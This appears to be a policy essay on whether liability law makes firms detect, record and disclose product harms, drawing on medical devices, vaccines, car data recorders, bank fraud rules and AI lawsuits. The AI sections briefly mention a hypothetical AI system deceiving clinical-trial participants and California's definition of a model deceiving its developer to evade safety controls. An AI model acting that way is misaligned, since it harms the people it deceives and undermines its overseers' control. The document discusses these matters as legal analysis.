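While a company was fighting lawsuits over a type of device, its probability of applying to sell a new device of that type in a given year fell by about 40%, from 37% to roughly 22%. The decline was about half as large for competitors selling the same type of device, and there was no such decline for the defendants' other products. New products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the litigation ended, but the litigation typically lasted about seven years.

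The delay may occur because making a product safer carries a legal risk. Lawyers for injured patients can sometimes use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, although the rules vary between states. The fall lasted as long as the lawsuits did, whether they were short or long, which supports this explanation.

The companies kept inventing during this time. They were more likely to file patents that mentioned safety or problems such as errors and failures, and such patents made up a larger share of their total. Devices introduced during and after litigation also had fewer reported deaths and injuries, both in total and as a share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo could not calculate injury rates, however, because they had no figures on how often doctors used each device.

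Their study also shows that victims' lawyers relied on a surveillance system the regulator had built. The FDA publishes most reports of device problems, and lawyers search them for possible cases. Between 1999 and 2019, it also accepted 5.8 million reports through a separate programme and kept them out of the public database, so lawyers could not see them. Companies with more public reports were more likely to be sued, but additional hidden reports made no difference.

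### Vaccines after manufacturers lost most of their liability

Childhood vaccines are the reverse case, because Congress shielded their manufacturers from most claims. By the mid-1980s, families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the vaccine's three American makers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

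Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families must first take their claims to a federal compensation programme funded by a tax on vaccines. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the dose they must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. A family can reject the result and sue, but *Bruesewitz* held that the Act rules out claims over a vaccine's design.

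The Act also required doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries, and required doctors to record the maker and batch number of each dose. In 1990, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from anyone. Its analysts look for conditions that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine. The reports alone cannot establish how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported and some illnesses follow a vaccination by coincidence.

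A second system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, helps with that problem by linking vaccination records to medical records at several large healthcare organisations. Researchers can then compare how often an illness occurs soon after a dose with how often it occurs at other times or in people who received a different vaccine.

The reporting system proved its value in 1999. It had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in infants given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Trials in about 10,000 vaccinated infants had been too small to show whether the vaccine caused the blockage. In July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine's use, and in October the manufacturer withdrew it. Later research put the risk at around one in 10,000.

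The statute's direct requirements explain the reporting better than the change in liability does. A legal duty gives doctors a reason to file reports, while protecting manufacturers from lawsuits does not. Federal agencies already collected reports of vaccine injuries before the Act, through two separate systems that the new one replaced. The FDA runs a similar system for ordinary drugs, whose makers have no such protection.

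The new compensation programme may still have encouraged surveillance, because it needed evidence about which injuries vaccines cause. A system of linked medical records existed for monitoring vaccines by 1990, while Congress did not order the FDA to build one for drugs until 2007. But governments recommend vaccines for nearly every healthy child and watch them closely for that reason too, so liability may not explain the gap.

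Public surveillance replaces only part of what lawsuits might have encouraged. Dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, Justice Sotomayor argued that without design claims, nobody would ensure that manufacturers kept improving their vaccines as science advanced. A reporting system can show that a vaccine is causing harm, but it does not compare that vaccine with a safer one that nobody has developed.

### Why cars record their own crashes

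An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data from around the time of a car crash, such as speed, braking, seat-belt use and when the airbags fired. It developed from the airbag's control unit, which has to measure deceleration anyway to trigger the airbag. Saving those measurements costs little, and engineers can use them to improve the airbags.

American safety regulators never required recorders in ordinary cars. In 2006, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set standards for recorders that carmakers chose to install, but it estimated that 64% of new light vehicles already had them, so the standards cannot explain why recorders first spread. The agency proposed making recorders compulsory in 2012 but dropped the plan in 2019 because nearly every new vehicle had one. Regulation still contributed indirectly, since federal law had made airbags compulsory in the late 1990s.

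Engineering convenience probably explains most of the spread of crash-data recorders, but the prospect of lawsuits gave carmakers another reason to keep the data. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), a driver claimed that her airbag had gone off without a crash and made her lose control. General Motors used the recorder's data to dispute her account, and an Illinois appeals court upheld the jury's verdict for the company. The same kind of data can also count against a carmaker, and it helped to expose General Motors' faulty ignition switches.

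A carmaker has much less reason to let other people read its crash data than to record it. In early 2010, when Toyota faced complaints about sudden acceleration, it reportedly had only one laptop in the United States that could read its recorders. Federal standards that took effect in 2012 require carmakers to make sure that a tool for reading the recorders is commercially available. Regulation did more to give victims and investigators access to the data than to get the recorders built.

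### Do lawsuits mostly pay for lawyers?

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that liability is expensive and adds little to the safety of many widely sold products. Victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for each dollar that victims receive, and regulators and customers already push companies to be careful. After contaminated Tylenol capsules killed seven people in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. The manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons, and by the end of the year Tylenol's share had recovered to 24%. Packaging that shows signs of tampering is a simple detection tool, and the company had an urgent commercial reason to adopt it regardless of what the courts might do.

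Polinsky and Shavell add that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable increase in safety from liability. But such effects are hard to measure, because accident statistics rarely separate accidents caused by defective products from those caused by misuse of safe ones, and counts of published court decisions miss the many lawsuits that settle.

Viscusi cites a stronger result from Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked state laws limiting liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths, between 1981 and 2000. That would mean liability had made people less safe overall. But the laws included damage caps that apply well beyond defective products, and most accidental deaths have nothing to do with a product's design. The result is better evidence about changes to injury law as a whole than about what manufacturers do.

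In a 1987 survey, the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder questioned 101 senior executives at the largest American public companies. More than half said that liability had led their companies to add safety features, and about a fifth said it had led them to decide against introducing new products. Executives may exaggerate both effects, but their answers agree with the medical device study, which found more safety research alongside fewer new products.

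Warnings are often the cheapest response to a lawsuit, and DuPont wrote its notices to implant makers partly to protect itself from suits. The *Restatement* generally requires a safer design where one is reasonable, even if the maker provides a warning. The Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI gave ChatGPT's warnings more weight, but that was a defamation case.

The objection is weakest for the harms that are hardest to detect. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers are less likely to punish a company for harms that are small, rare, delayed or difficult to trace to a product. But victims who cannot trace a harm to a product cannot easily sue over it either. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not customers, such as homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes.

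### Why DuPont left and carmakers kept recording

DuPont could do little to reduce its risk by looking for harm. It did not design the implants or treat the patients, and no test of its raw material would have shown how a finished implant would wear inside a jaw. DuPont earned so little from these sales that leaving the market cost less than investigating the harm. The device companies in the later study controlled their designs and earned enough from them to stay, so they worked on safer products, though they waited for the lawsuits to end before selling them.

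Liability seems to have encouraged detection mainly where a company or a doctor could collect the information cheaply and act on it. A carmaker already had the sensors and could adjust its airbags, and an anaesthetist with an oximeter could restore a patient's oxygen within minutes. Governments ordered the largest surveillance systems for vaccines and medical devices, where the evidence was scattered among thousands of doctors.

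Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers might withdraw from AI as DuPont did from implants. They think withdrawal is most likely when harms are hard to predict and the supplier's customers are small firms that would go bankrupt before paying for them. An AI developer that sells a start-up access to its model may fit this description, but if the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can see far more of what the start-up does than DuPont could see of an implant. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot see how they use it, and it cannot stop supplying people who already have a copy.

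## What happened when banks, and not their customers, had to pay for payment fraud?

Unlike DuPont, which could not see what happened to its material inside a patient's jaw, a bank records every payment its customers make and can stop one before the money leaves. Payment fraud also offers the cleanest comparison of liability rules, because banks in different countries faced the same kinds of theft with similar technology, but different parties paid for the losses. In two later cases, the rule changed on a known date.

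### Phantom withdrawals

By the early 1990s, bank customers in the United States and Britain were disputing cash machine withdrawals they said they had never made. The computer scientist Ross Anderson investigated these "phantom withdrawals" for *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). An American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer was committing fraud. British regulators and courts were less demanding, and British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. They told customers they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

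Some customers lied to get refunds under the American rule, but false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson credits the rule with promoting security technologies such as cryptography and video. Banks that had to prove who made a withdrawal had more reason to install cameras than British banks that could reject a complaint without a photograph.

British banks also learned less about the fraud. Branch staff turned complainants away, and the banks could not look for patterns because they had no central records of complaints. They argued that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home must be the customer's fault. But when bank employees stole cards and PINs, the withdrawals usually took place near the victim's home too. In June 1992, a minister said that errors affected at most two of the three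 million daily cash machine transactions, or one in 1.5 million. The official estimate rose to one in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit, and Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

American banks may have spent less on security than European banks but spent it more effectively, Anderson wrote in a 2001 essay, *Why Information Security Is Hard*. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* may partly explain why. It argues that banks use security systems to transfer liability to their customers, which a system can do by helping the bank win disputes, even if it doesn't catch thieves.

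The evidence on spending is weak because Anderson studied how systems failed, not what banks in each country spent. He relied on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and published work, and he was advising the customers in the lawsuit at the time. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) reports that 2,000 people sued 13 banks. Liability also did not make every American bank careful. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own card transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had installed security modules, the locked-down computers that keep PINs hidden from a bank's own programmers. Anderson's *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems* reports that British banks later limited customers' liability for disputed withdrawals to £50, which narrowed the difference between the two countries.

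### Chip cards and the October 2015 deadline

On October 1, 2015, the main American card networks changed who pays when a thief uses a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, the bank that issued the card had usually paid. Under the new rule, the party with the older technology paid. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only magnetic stripes, the shop generally paid. If both had upgraded, the bank still paid. The networks imposed this rule through their contracts, without any new law.

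A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it has a working card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which the issuing bank checks. Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations accepting chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in 2019. It reported that losses from counterfeit cards at merchants that had upgraded were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

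Much of the fraud moved online, where a buyer types in the card number and the chip plays no part. A Federal Reserve study found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because people were buying more online. Britain adopted chips about a decade earlier, and remote purchases made up most of its card fraud losses in 2025, £423.5 million of £594.9 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

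The deadline probably sped up the adoption of chips, although large thefts of card data from retailers had already given banks and shops a reason to upgrade. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to convert, got extensions until April 2021, and many put off the work. The rule was effective partly because it specified the tool shops needed. A shop could escape liability for counterfeit cards by buying a chip reader, but the rule gave it no new reason to look for other kinds of fraud.

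### When the customer sends the money

A chip doesn't help if a fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment herself. Suppose a caller claims to be from her bank, tells her that her savings are at risk, and gets her to transfer £4,000 to a "safe" account. The British call this an authorised push payment scam. The account usually belongs to a "mule", someone who receives stolen money and passes it on, sometimes unwittingly.

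Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams. The customer's bank normally has to pay her within five business days, and it can then recover half from the bank that received the money. In this case, each bank would lose £2,000. The maximum required refund is £85,000 per claim, and the customer's bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse a grossly negligent customer, for instance one who ignored a clear warning, unless a vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.

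Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, its members returned 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside it, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, returned 17%. Receiving banks generally paid nothing in either case. The new rule therefore changed some firms' incentives much more than others', which helps to separate its effect from other changes at the time. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), uses these differences to assess the rule's first year.

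| | Sending bank | Receiving bank |
|---|---|---|
| Information it holds | The customer's usual payments, device and behaviour | Who opened the account, what arrives and how fast it leaves |
| Tools that firms added or improved | Transaction classifiers, warnings for particular scams, payment holds, staff who call customers | Classifiers for incoming payments and account applications, outside services that trace mules, faster freezes |
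| What these tools tend to miss | Small purchases that look normal; customers who refuse to believe they are being deceived | Accounts that the same criminals open at other banks |

Of the 23 firms that supplied information, 20 reported more in-house monitoring of outgoing payments. A large bank that had belonged to the voluntary code told the evaluators that it had already planned its new tools for outgoing payments, but that the equal split of losses had strengthened the case for a new system to monitor incoming ones. A firm outside the code expected its annual losses to rise to £15 million or £20 million, so its chief executive led a review of its controls. The firm added machine-learning models and began to hold suspicious payments for investigation. Its losses were about half the forecast.

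An equal split still gives each bank too little reason to invest. Suppose a receiving bank could spend £100,000 on a tool that detects mule accounts and prevents £150,000 of refunds. Because the bank pays half of each refund, it would save only £75,000, so it would not buy the tool. The sending banks would save the other £75,000 without paying for the tool. Sharing data on suspicious accounts has a similar problem, because it is of little use until most firms take part. Frontier Economics' technical report notes that efforts to make such sharing compulsory have stalled.

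### Did fraud fall?

The value of these scams was about 21% (£73 million) lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some did not cut theirs at all. This is what one would expect if liability drove the improvement, since the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose.

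But firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next, even if nothing changes. Some of the worst firms also still lacked basic controls and may have been catching up anyway. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Frontier Economics therefore calls the rule a key driver of the fall but doesn't say how much of the fall it caused.

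However, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that losses to authorised scams rose to £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell by 2% to £343.5 million. These figures come from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the customer makes the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so some of the recent claims concern payments made before the rule.

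That delay probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even without investment scams, UK Finance's claims figures were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. The evaluation's data stop in September 2025, so they cannot show whether scams have increased since then. The number of scam payments was already rising by that summer, reaching 44,600 in June, compared with a monthly average of 39,600 before the rule. Some firms reported that fraudsters were getting victims to split large payments into smaller ones to avoid triggering alerts.

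Victims recovered more of their losses. The share refunded rose from 54% to 65% overall, and from 16% to 35% at firms outside the old code. The PSR (2026) puts the share at 88%, or £316 million over the 18 months to March 2026, but this counts only claims that firms accepted as eligible. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total so far.

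In the first year, banks' total refund bill stayed about the same, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detection and prevention. Subtracting those costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million.

This gain could disappear if the rule moved fraud to payments it does not cover, such as those sent abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Annual losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that entire increase, and scams that take longer to report fell as much as the others, the result would be between a net loss of £4 million and a net gain of £8 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, though they were already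 growing before the regulator settled the policy.

### Blocked payments and frozen accounts

The industry's headline totals for blocked payments are of little use for judging the new rule, because they cover unauthorised fraud. UK Finance (2025) reported £870 million stopped in the first half of 2025. BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* gives £810.5 million for the first half of 2026.

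For authorised scams, the evidence comes from individual firms' accounts of their own successes. One bank added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone. Together with new detection rules, this helped to cut reports of scammers impersonating the bank by more than 70%. Another bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-paid fraud staff. By 2025, four years after it began investing in better detection, it was detecting only 53% of the value of attempted scams.

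Firms also froze and closed more suspected mule accounts and became stricter about who could open one. They gave the evaluators no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they delayed or how often they were wrong. The missing figures matter because a bank has to refund the customer if it misses a scam, whereas wrongly stopping a payment mostly just annoys the customer. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever before. A consumer organisation described a customer with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and suffered when her bank froze her account. However, the ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers were grateful for the intervention.

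Banks argue that the rule leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier and perhaps more cheaply. About 69% of cases begin on online platforms, but these account for only 30% of losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* calls for the communications regulator to impose stronger duties on the largest platforms. The PSR agrees that technology and telephone companies should do more. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the refund policy for December 2026.

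### From banks to AI deployers

The receiving banks are the most useful precedent for AI deployers. They already held information about mule accounts, and many began to use it more seriously once they had to pay for the losses. A company that runs an AI agent may similarly have logs it never examines because other people pay for the agent's mistakes. If it had to refund them, it would have more reason to search those logs.

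Banks can trace and measure fraud losses more easily than many deployers can trace and measure the harm their AI systems cause. A fraudulent payment appears on a statement as an exact sum, and the payment system identifies both banks. By contrast, a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects sees only the rejection and may not know that the employer used AI. Neither she nor the employer can easily put a price on the mistake. Even with payment scams, only about half of the victims in a 2025 survey tried to get their money back.

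Banks also see enough fraud to train a classifier. British customers made roughly 35,000 scam payments a month in the year after the rule, and most victims complained within months. A small clinic might see a few serious AI errors a year and learn of some only when a patient falls ill. It would have to rely on tools that someone else built and tested with data from many clinics.

Under the refund rule, victims also don't need the proof that a negligence claim requires, so a negligence law would probably put less pressure on AI deployers for each harmful event. The closest match to the British rule would be a duty to refund unauthorised purchases by AI shopping agents, where the loss is also a sum of money and a bank has a record of the payment.

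## When does liability make firms look less?

British banks had a reason to search for mule accounts because they had to refund victims whether or not they had noticed the fraud. But when liability depends on what a firm knew, searching can produce evidence against it. In *Stratton Oakmont*, the court penalised Prodigy for screening messages, and a video host can still avoid red-flag knowledge by not looking closely at particular uploads. Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a product, investigate an accident or read their users' chats.

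### When it pays not to know

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their activity is before they decide how careful to be. Under strict liability, they buy the information whenever it is worth its cost, because they pay for the harm whether or not they knew of the danger. A negligence rule can have the same effect if courts also ask what the firm should have found out. If courts consider only what the firm knew, it may be better off not learning about the danger.

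For example, suppose a new product has a one-in-five chance of having a flaw that will cause $10 million of harm. A $500,000 test would reveal the flaw, and a $3 million repair would remove it. Repairing the product without testing it isn't worthwhile, because the repair costs $3 million and prevents only $2 million of expected harm. Testing first, and repairing only if the test finds the flaw, costs an average of $1.1 million, which is $500,000 for the test plus a one-in-five chance of a $3 million repair.

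| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and victims can always prove the cause | $2 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
| Negligence, and the firm should have known | $2 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
| Liability only for flaws the firm knew about | Nothing | $1.1 million | No |
| Strict liability, but without the firm's test data only a quarter of claims succeed | $500,000 | $1.1 million | No |

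Under an actual-knowledge rule, the firm would refuse the test even if it were free, because finding the flaw would force it to spend $3 million on the repair. Strict liability also discourages testing when victims cannot prove what harmed them. With these numbers, the firm tests only if more than 55% of claims would succeed without its data.

### Untested chemicals and unwritten reports

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this problem of proof in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Courts may hold a chemical company to an expert's knowledge, as they did in the *Borel* asbestos case, but a sick worker still has to prove that the chemical can cause his disease. Often only the company has the money and access to study the chemical, so the worker may have no case if the company runs no tests.

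In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for basic toxicity data on the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found no public data for 43% of them and a full set for only 7%. These gaps fit Wagner's theory, but it isn't the only explanation, since tests cost money and American law did not require them before most chemicals went on sale. Companies later supplied data on more than 2,000 of the chemicals under a voluntary EPA programme, when the likely alternative was compulsory testing.

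Some employees at General Motors said they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, according to a 2014 report by Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate its faulty ignition switches. For years, GM had sold small cars whose switches could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Its engineers knew that the cars could stall but treated this as a matter of customer convenience. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM had also told staff, in a 2008 training presentation, to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous". This caution reflected the risk of recalls as well as lawsuits, because a carmaker must recall cars that have a safety defect.

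But a lawsuit also helped expose the switch. After Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash, an engineer working for her family's lawyer compared her car's switch with a newer one and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number, which had made the fault harder to trace. GM began its recall in 2014.

Fear of litigation also affects how companies investigate cyberattacks. After a breach, a company often has its lawyers hire the forensic investigators, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, and limited the information shared with the company's own security staff.

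A 2020 court decision against the bank Capital One shows why lawyers are cautious. The bank had shared a breach report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court treated this as a sign that the report served ordinary business purposes and ordered the bank to give it to the people suing. A company that shares a breach report so that others can learn from it may therefore lose the right to keep the report private. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds no reason why AI incidents would be different.

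GM and the hacked companies both looked into what had gone wrong. The evidence that liability stops firms from recording and sharing what they find is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops them from looking.

### Would AI developers stop testing?

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer can cite its investigation as proof of reasonable care, but records of the investigation may also help a victim prove causation. They can also show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation.

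Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation to look less for risks, but regulators can order them to test their products or disclose risks. Ramakrishnan is more worried about AI because society relies on a few companies to discover risks that nobody yet understands well. He goes slightly too far in writing that AI development has no such regulatory regime, since California already requires some reports.

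Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence of fault would still increase what juries award, and evidence of causation would become more damaging because a victim would need to prove little else. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. If a criminal uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims may struggle to show which model it was, whereas the developer can log the use of a model on its own servers. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a jury might at least find that choice unreasonable, a counterweight that strict liability lacks.

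Some legal scholars expect liability to make firms look more. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), a reply to the article by van der Merwe and colleagues, argues that strict liability would reward developers for seeking out new safety measures. That agrees with Shavell's model, but it also depends on victims being able to trace the harm.

Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million. Weil would not require proof of malice or recklessness, so ignorance of the risk would not be a defense. But the participants would still need evidence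 of how dangerous the system was, and a developer facing a $2 billion award would have a strong reason not to produce that evidence.

Another of Weil's proposals, requiring developers of potentially dangerous models to carry liability insurance, deals with this problem better. An insurer could refuse to cover a model until the developer showed it convincing test results, which would give developers a reason to look for dangers before anyone was hurt.

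Testing already has some value in court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week before releasing the model he used. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. A developer with no test results would have had a weaker answer. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that courts would excuse a developer on the grounds that nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour, and he found no developer that had tried this defence.

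Lawsuits may therefore affect which tests developers run more than how many they run. A developer has good reason to run recognised tests that it expects its model to pass, and less reason to search for a hazard that nobody has mentioned. Neither Ramakrishnan nor Weil offers data on how AI developers have responded.

### What OpenAI knew about two shootings

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The man accused of the shooting allegedly had long conversations with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon most effectively (Lior 2026, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*). OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the attack, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does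 not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

In its other major case, OpenAI cannot as easily say that it knew nothing. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected her account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They banned her but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

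Victims' families and British Columbia have sued OpenAI. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI replies that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

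OpenAI's detection system strengthened the case against the company in Canada. If OpenAI had never scanned the user's chats, it could have made the same argument it made in Florida. *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over a user's suicide, raises a similar problem. The user's father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

So far, OpenAI has responded by promising to monitor users more closely. O'Leary wrote that it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police, would now report the account it banned in June 2025, and would improve its detection of banned users who return. This counts against a simple prediction that lawsuits reduce monitoring. But Canadian ministers had just questioned the company about the shooting, so it may have been responding more to political pressure than to liability.

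### A duty to warn

The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and he later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that impose such a duty and 17 that permit a warning but don't require one.

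A duty like this could increase or reduce the monitoring of chats, depending on what triggers it. Lior proposes a narrow duty that would begin only after an automated system flags a user and a person reviews the case. A company could then reduce its risk of liability by having people review fewer cases. Lior accepts that a broad duty might lead companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse. In the YouTube case, the court read wilful blindness to cover deliberate avoidance of specific facts, but not general ignorance. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a company that ignored 38 flags would be easier to hold liable than one that never built a flagging system.

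A duty based on what the company should have known would instead push it towards scanning everyone. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, asks whether the same reasoning would require cars to report drivers who seem drunk, or voice assistants to report suspicious questions. It suggests that legislatures or courts may have to stop ordinary tort principles from forcing manufacturers to spy on their customers.

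Even an accurate classifier would wrongly flag many people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Van Rootselaar attacked. Suppose one in a million was planning serious violence, and a classifier caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other users. It would find 720 dangerous users and flag about 80,000 harmless ones, or about 111 for each dangerous user it found. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but only by reading private conversations, including fiction and confessions that users never meant anyone to see.

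*When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes disagreement among people who have done this work. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do, because the police are better placed to judge a threat. He said OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could make its product look bad, since a report about a user also reveals what the chatbot told them. Yahoo's security chief, Sean Zadig, objects that mandatory reporting could turn companies into government agents and make their searches unconstitutional, the same concern that has kept scanning for child abuse images voluntary. A former FBI agent warned that more reports could overwhelm the police.

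Users may also respond by leaving. According to OpenAI, after ChatGPT gave a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. A duty that applied only to large companies would do little about people who switch to models running on their own computers.

Laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients give another reason for caution. Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that these laws were associated with a 5% increase in homicides. The laws might lead therapists to avoid dangerous patients, or patients to stop confiding in their therapists. But 5% seems large for a rule that affects only killers who would have seen a therapist, so something else may explain part of the increase.

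### Ordering firms to report

Mandatory reporting gives a company a reason to disclose what it would otherwise keep quiet. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require reporting of serious incidents involving frontier models. The federal government has issued only a demand.

| Measure | Who must report | Deadline | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
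| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House task force statement, October 9, 2026 | Companies with incidents "involving their models" | Immediately | Unspecified |

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls outside a test, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It does not include a user's chats about gun violence, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025 even if it had been in force.

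California's deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a developer doesn't have to report incidents it hasn't found. Other parts of the law make it harder to stay ignorant. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But a purely self-interested company would still risk a $1 million fine rather than hand over evidence that could cost it $100 million in court.

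The White House demand is broader and less certain. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force issued it after Anthropic disclosed a breach, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. The demand doesn't define an incident or state a penalty, so company lawyers can decide that an embarrassing event does not count. The administration also prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, so it is asking companies to disclose incidents immediately while relying on lawsuits that could punish them for what they disclose.

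### Protecting what firms find

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends an anonymised reporting system for AI, modelled on one in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation workers, removed identifying details and published the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime. An AI version could reveal faults that several developers share, but it would be less effective at revealing incidents that only one company could have had, because readers could guess which company it was.

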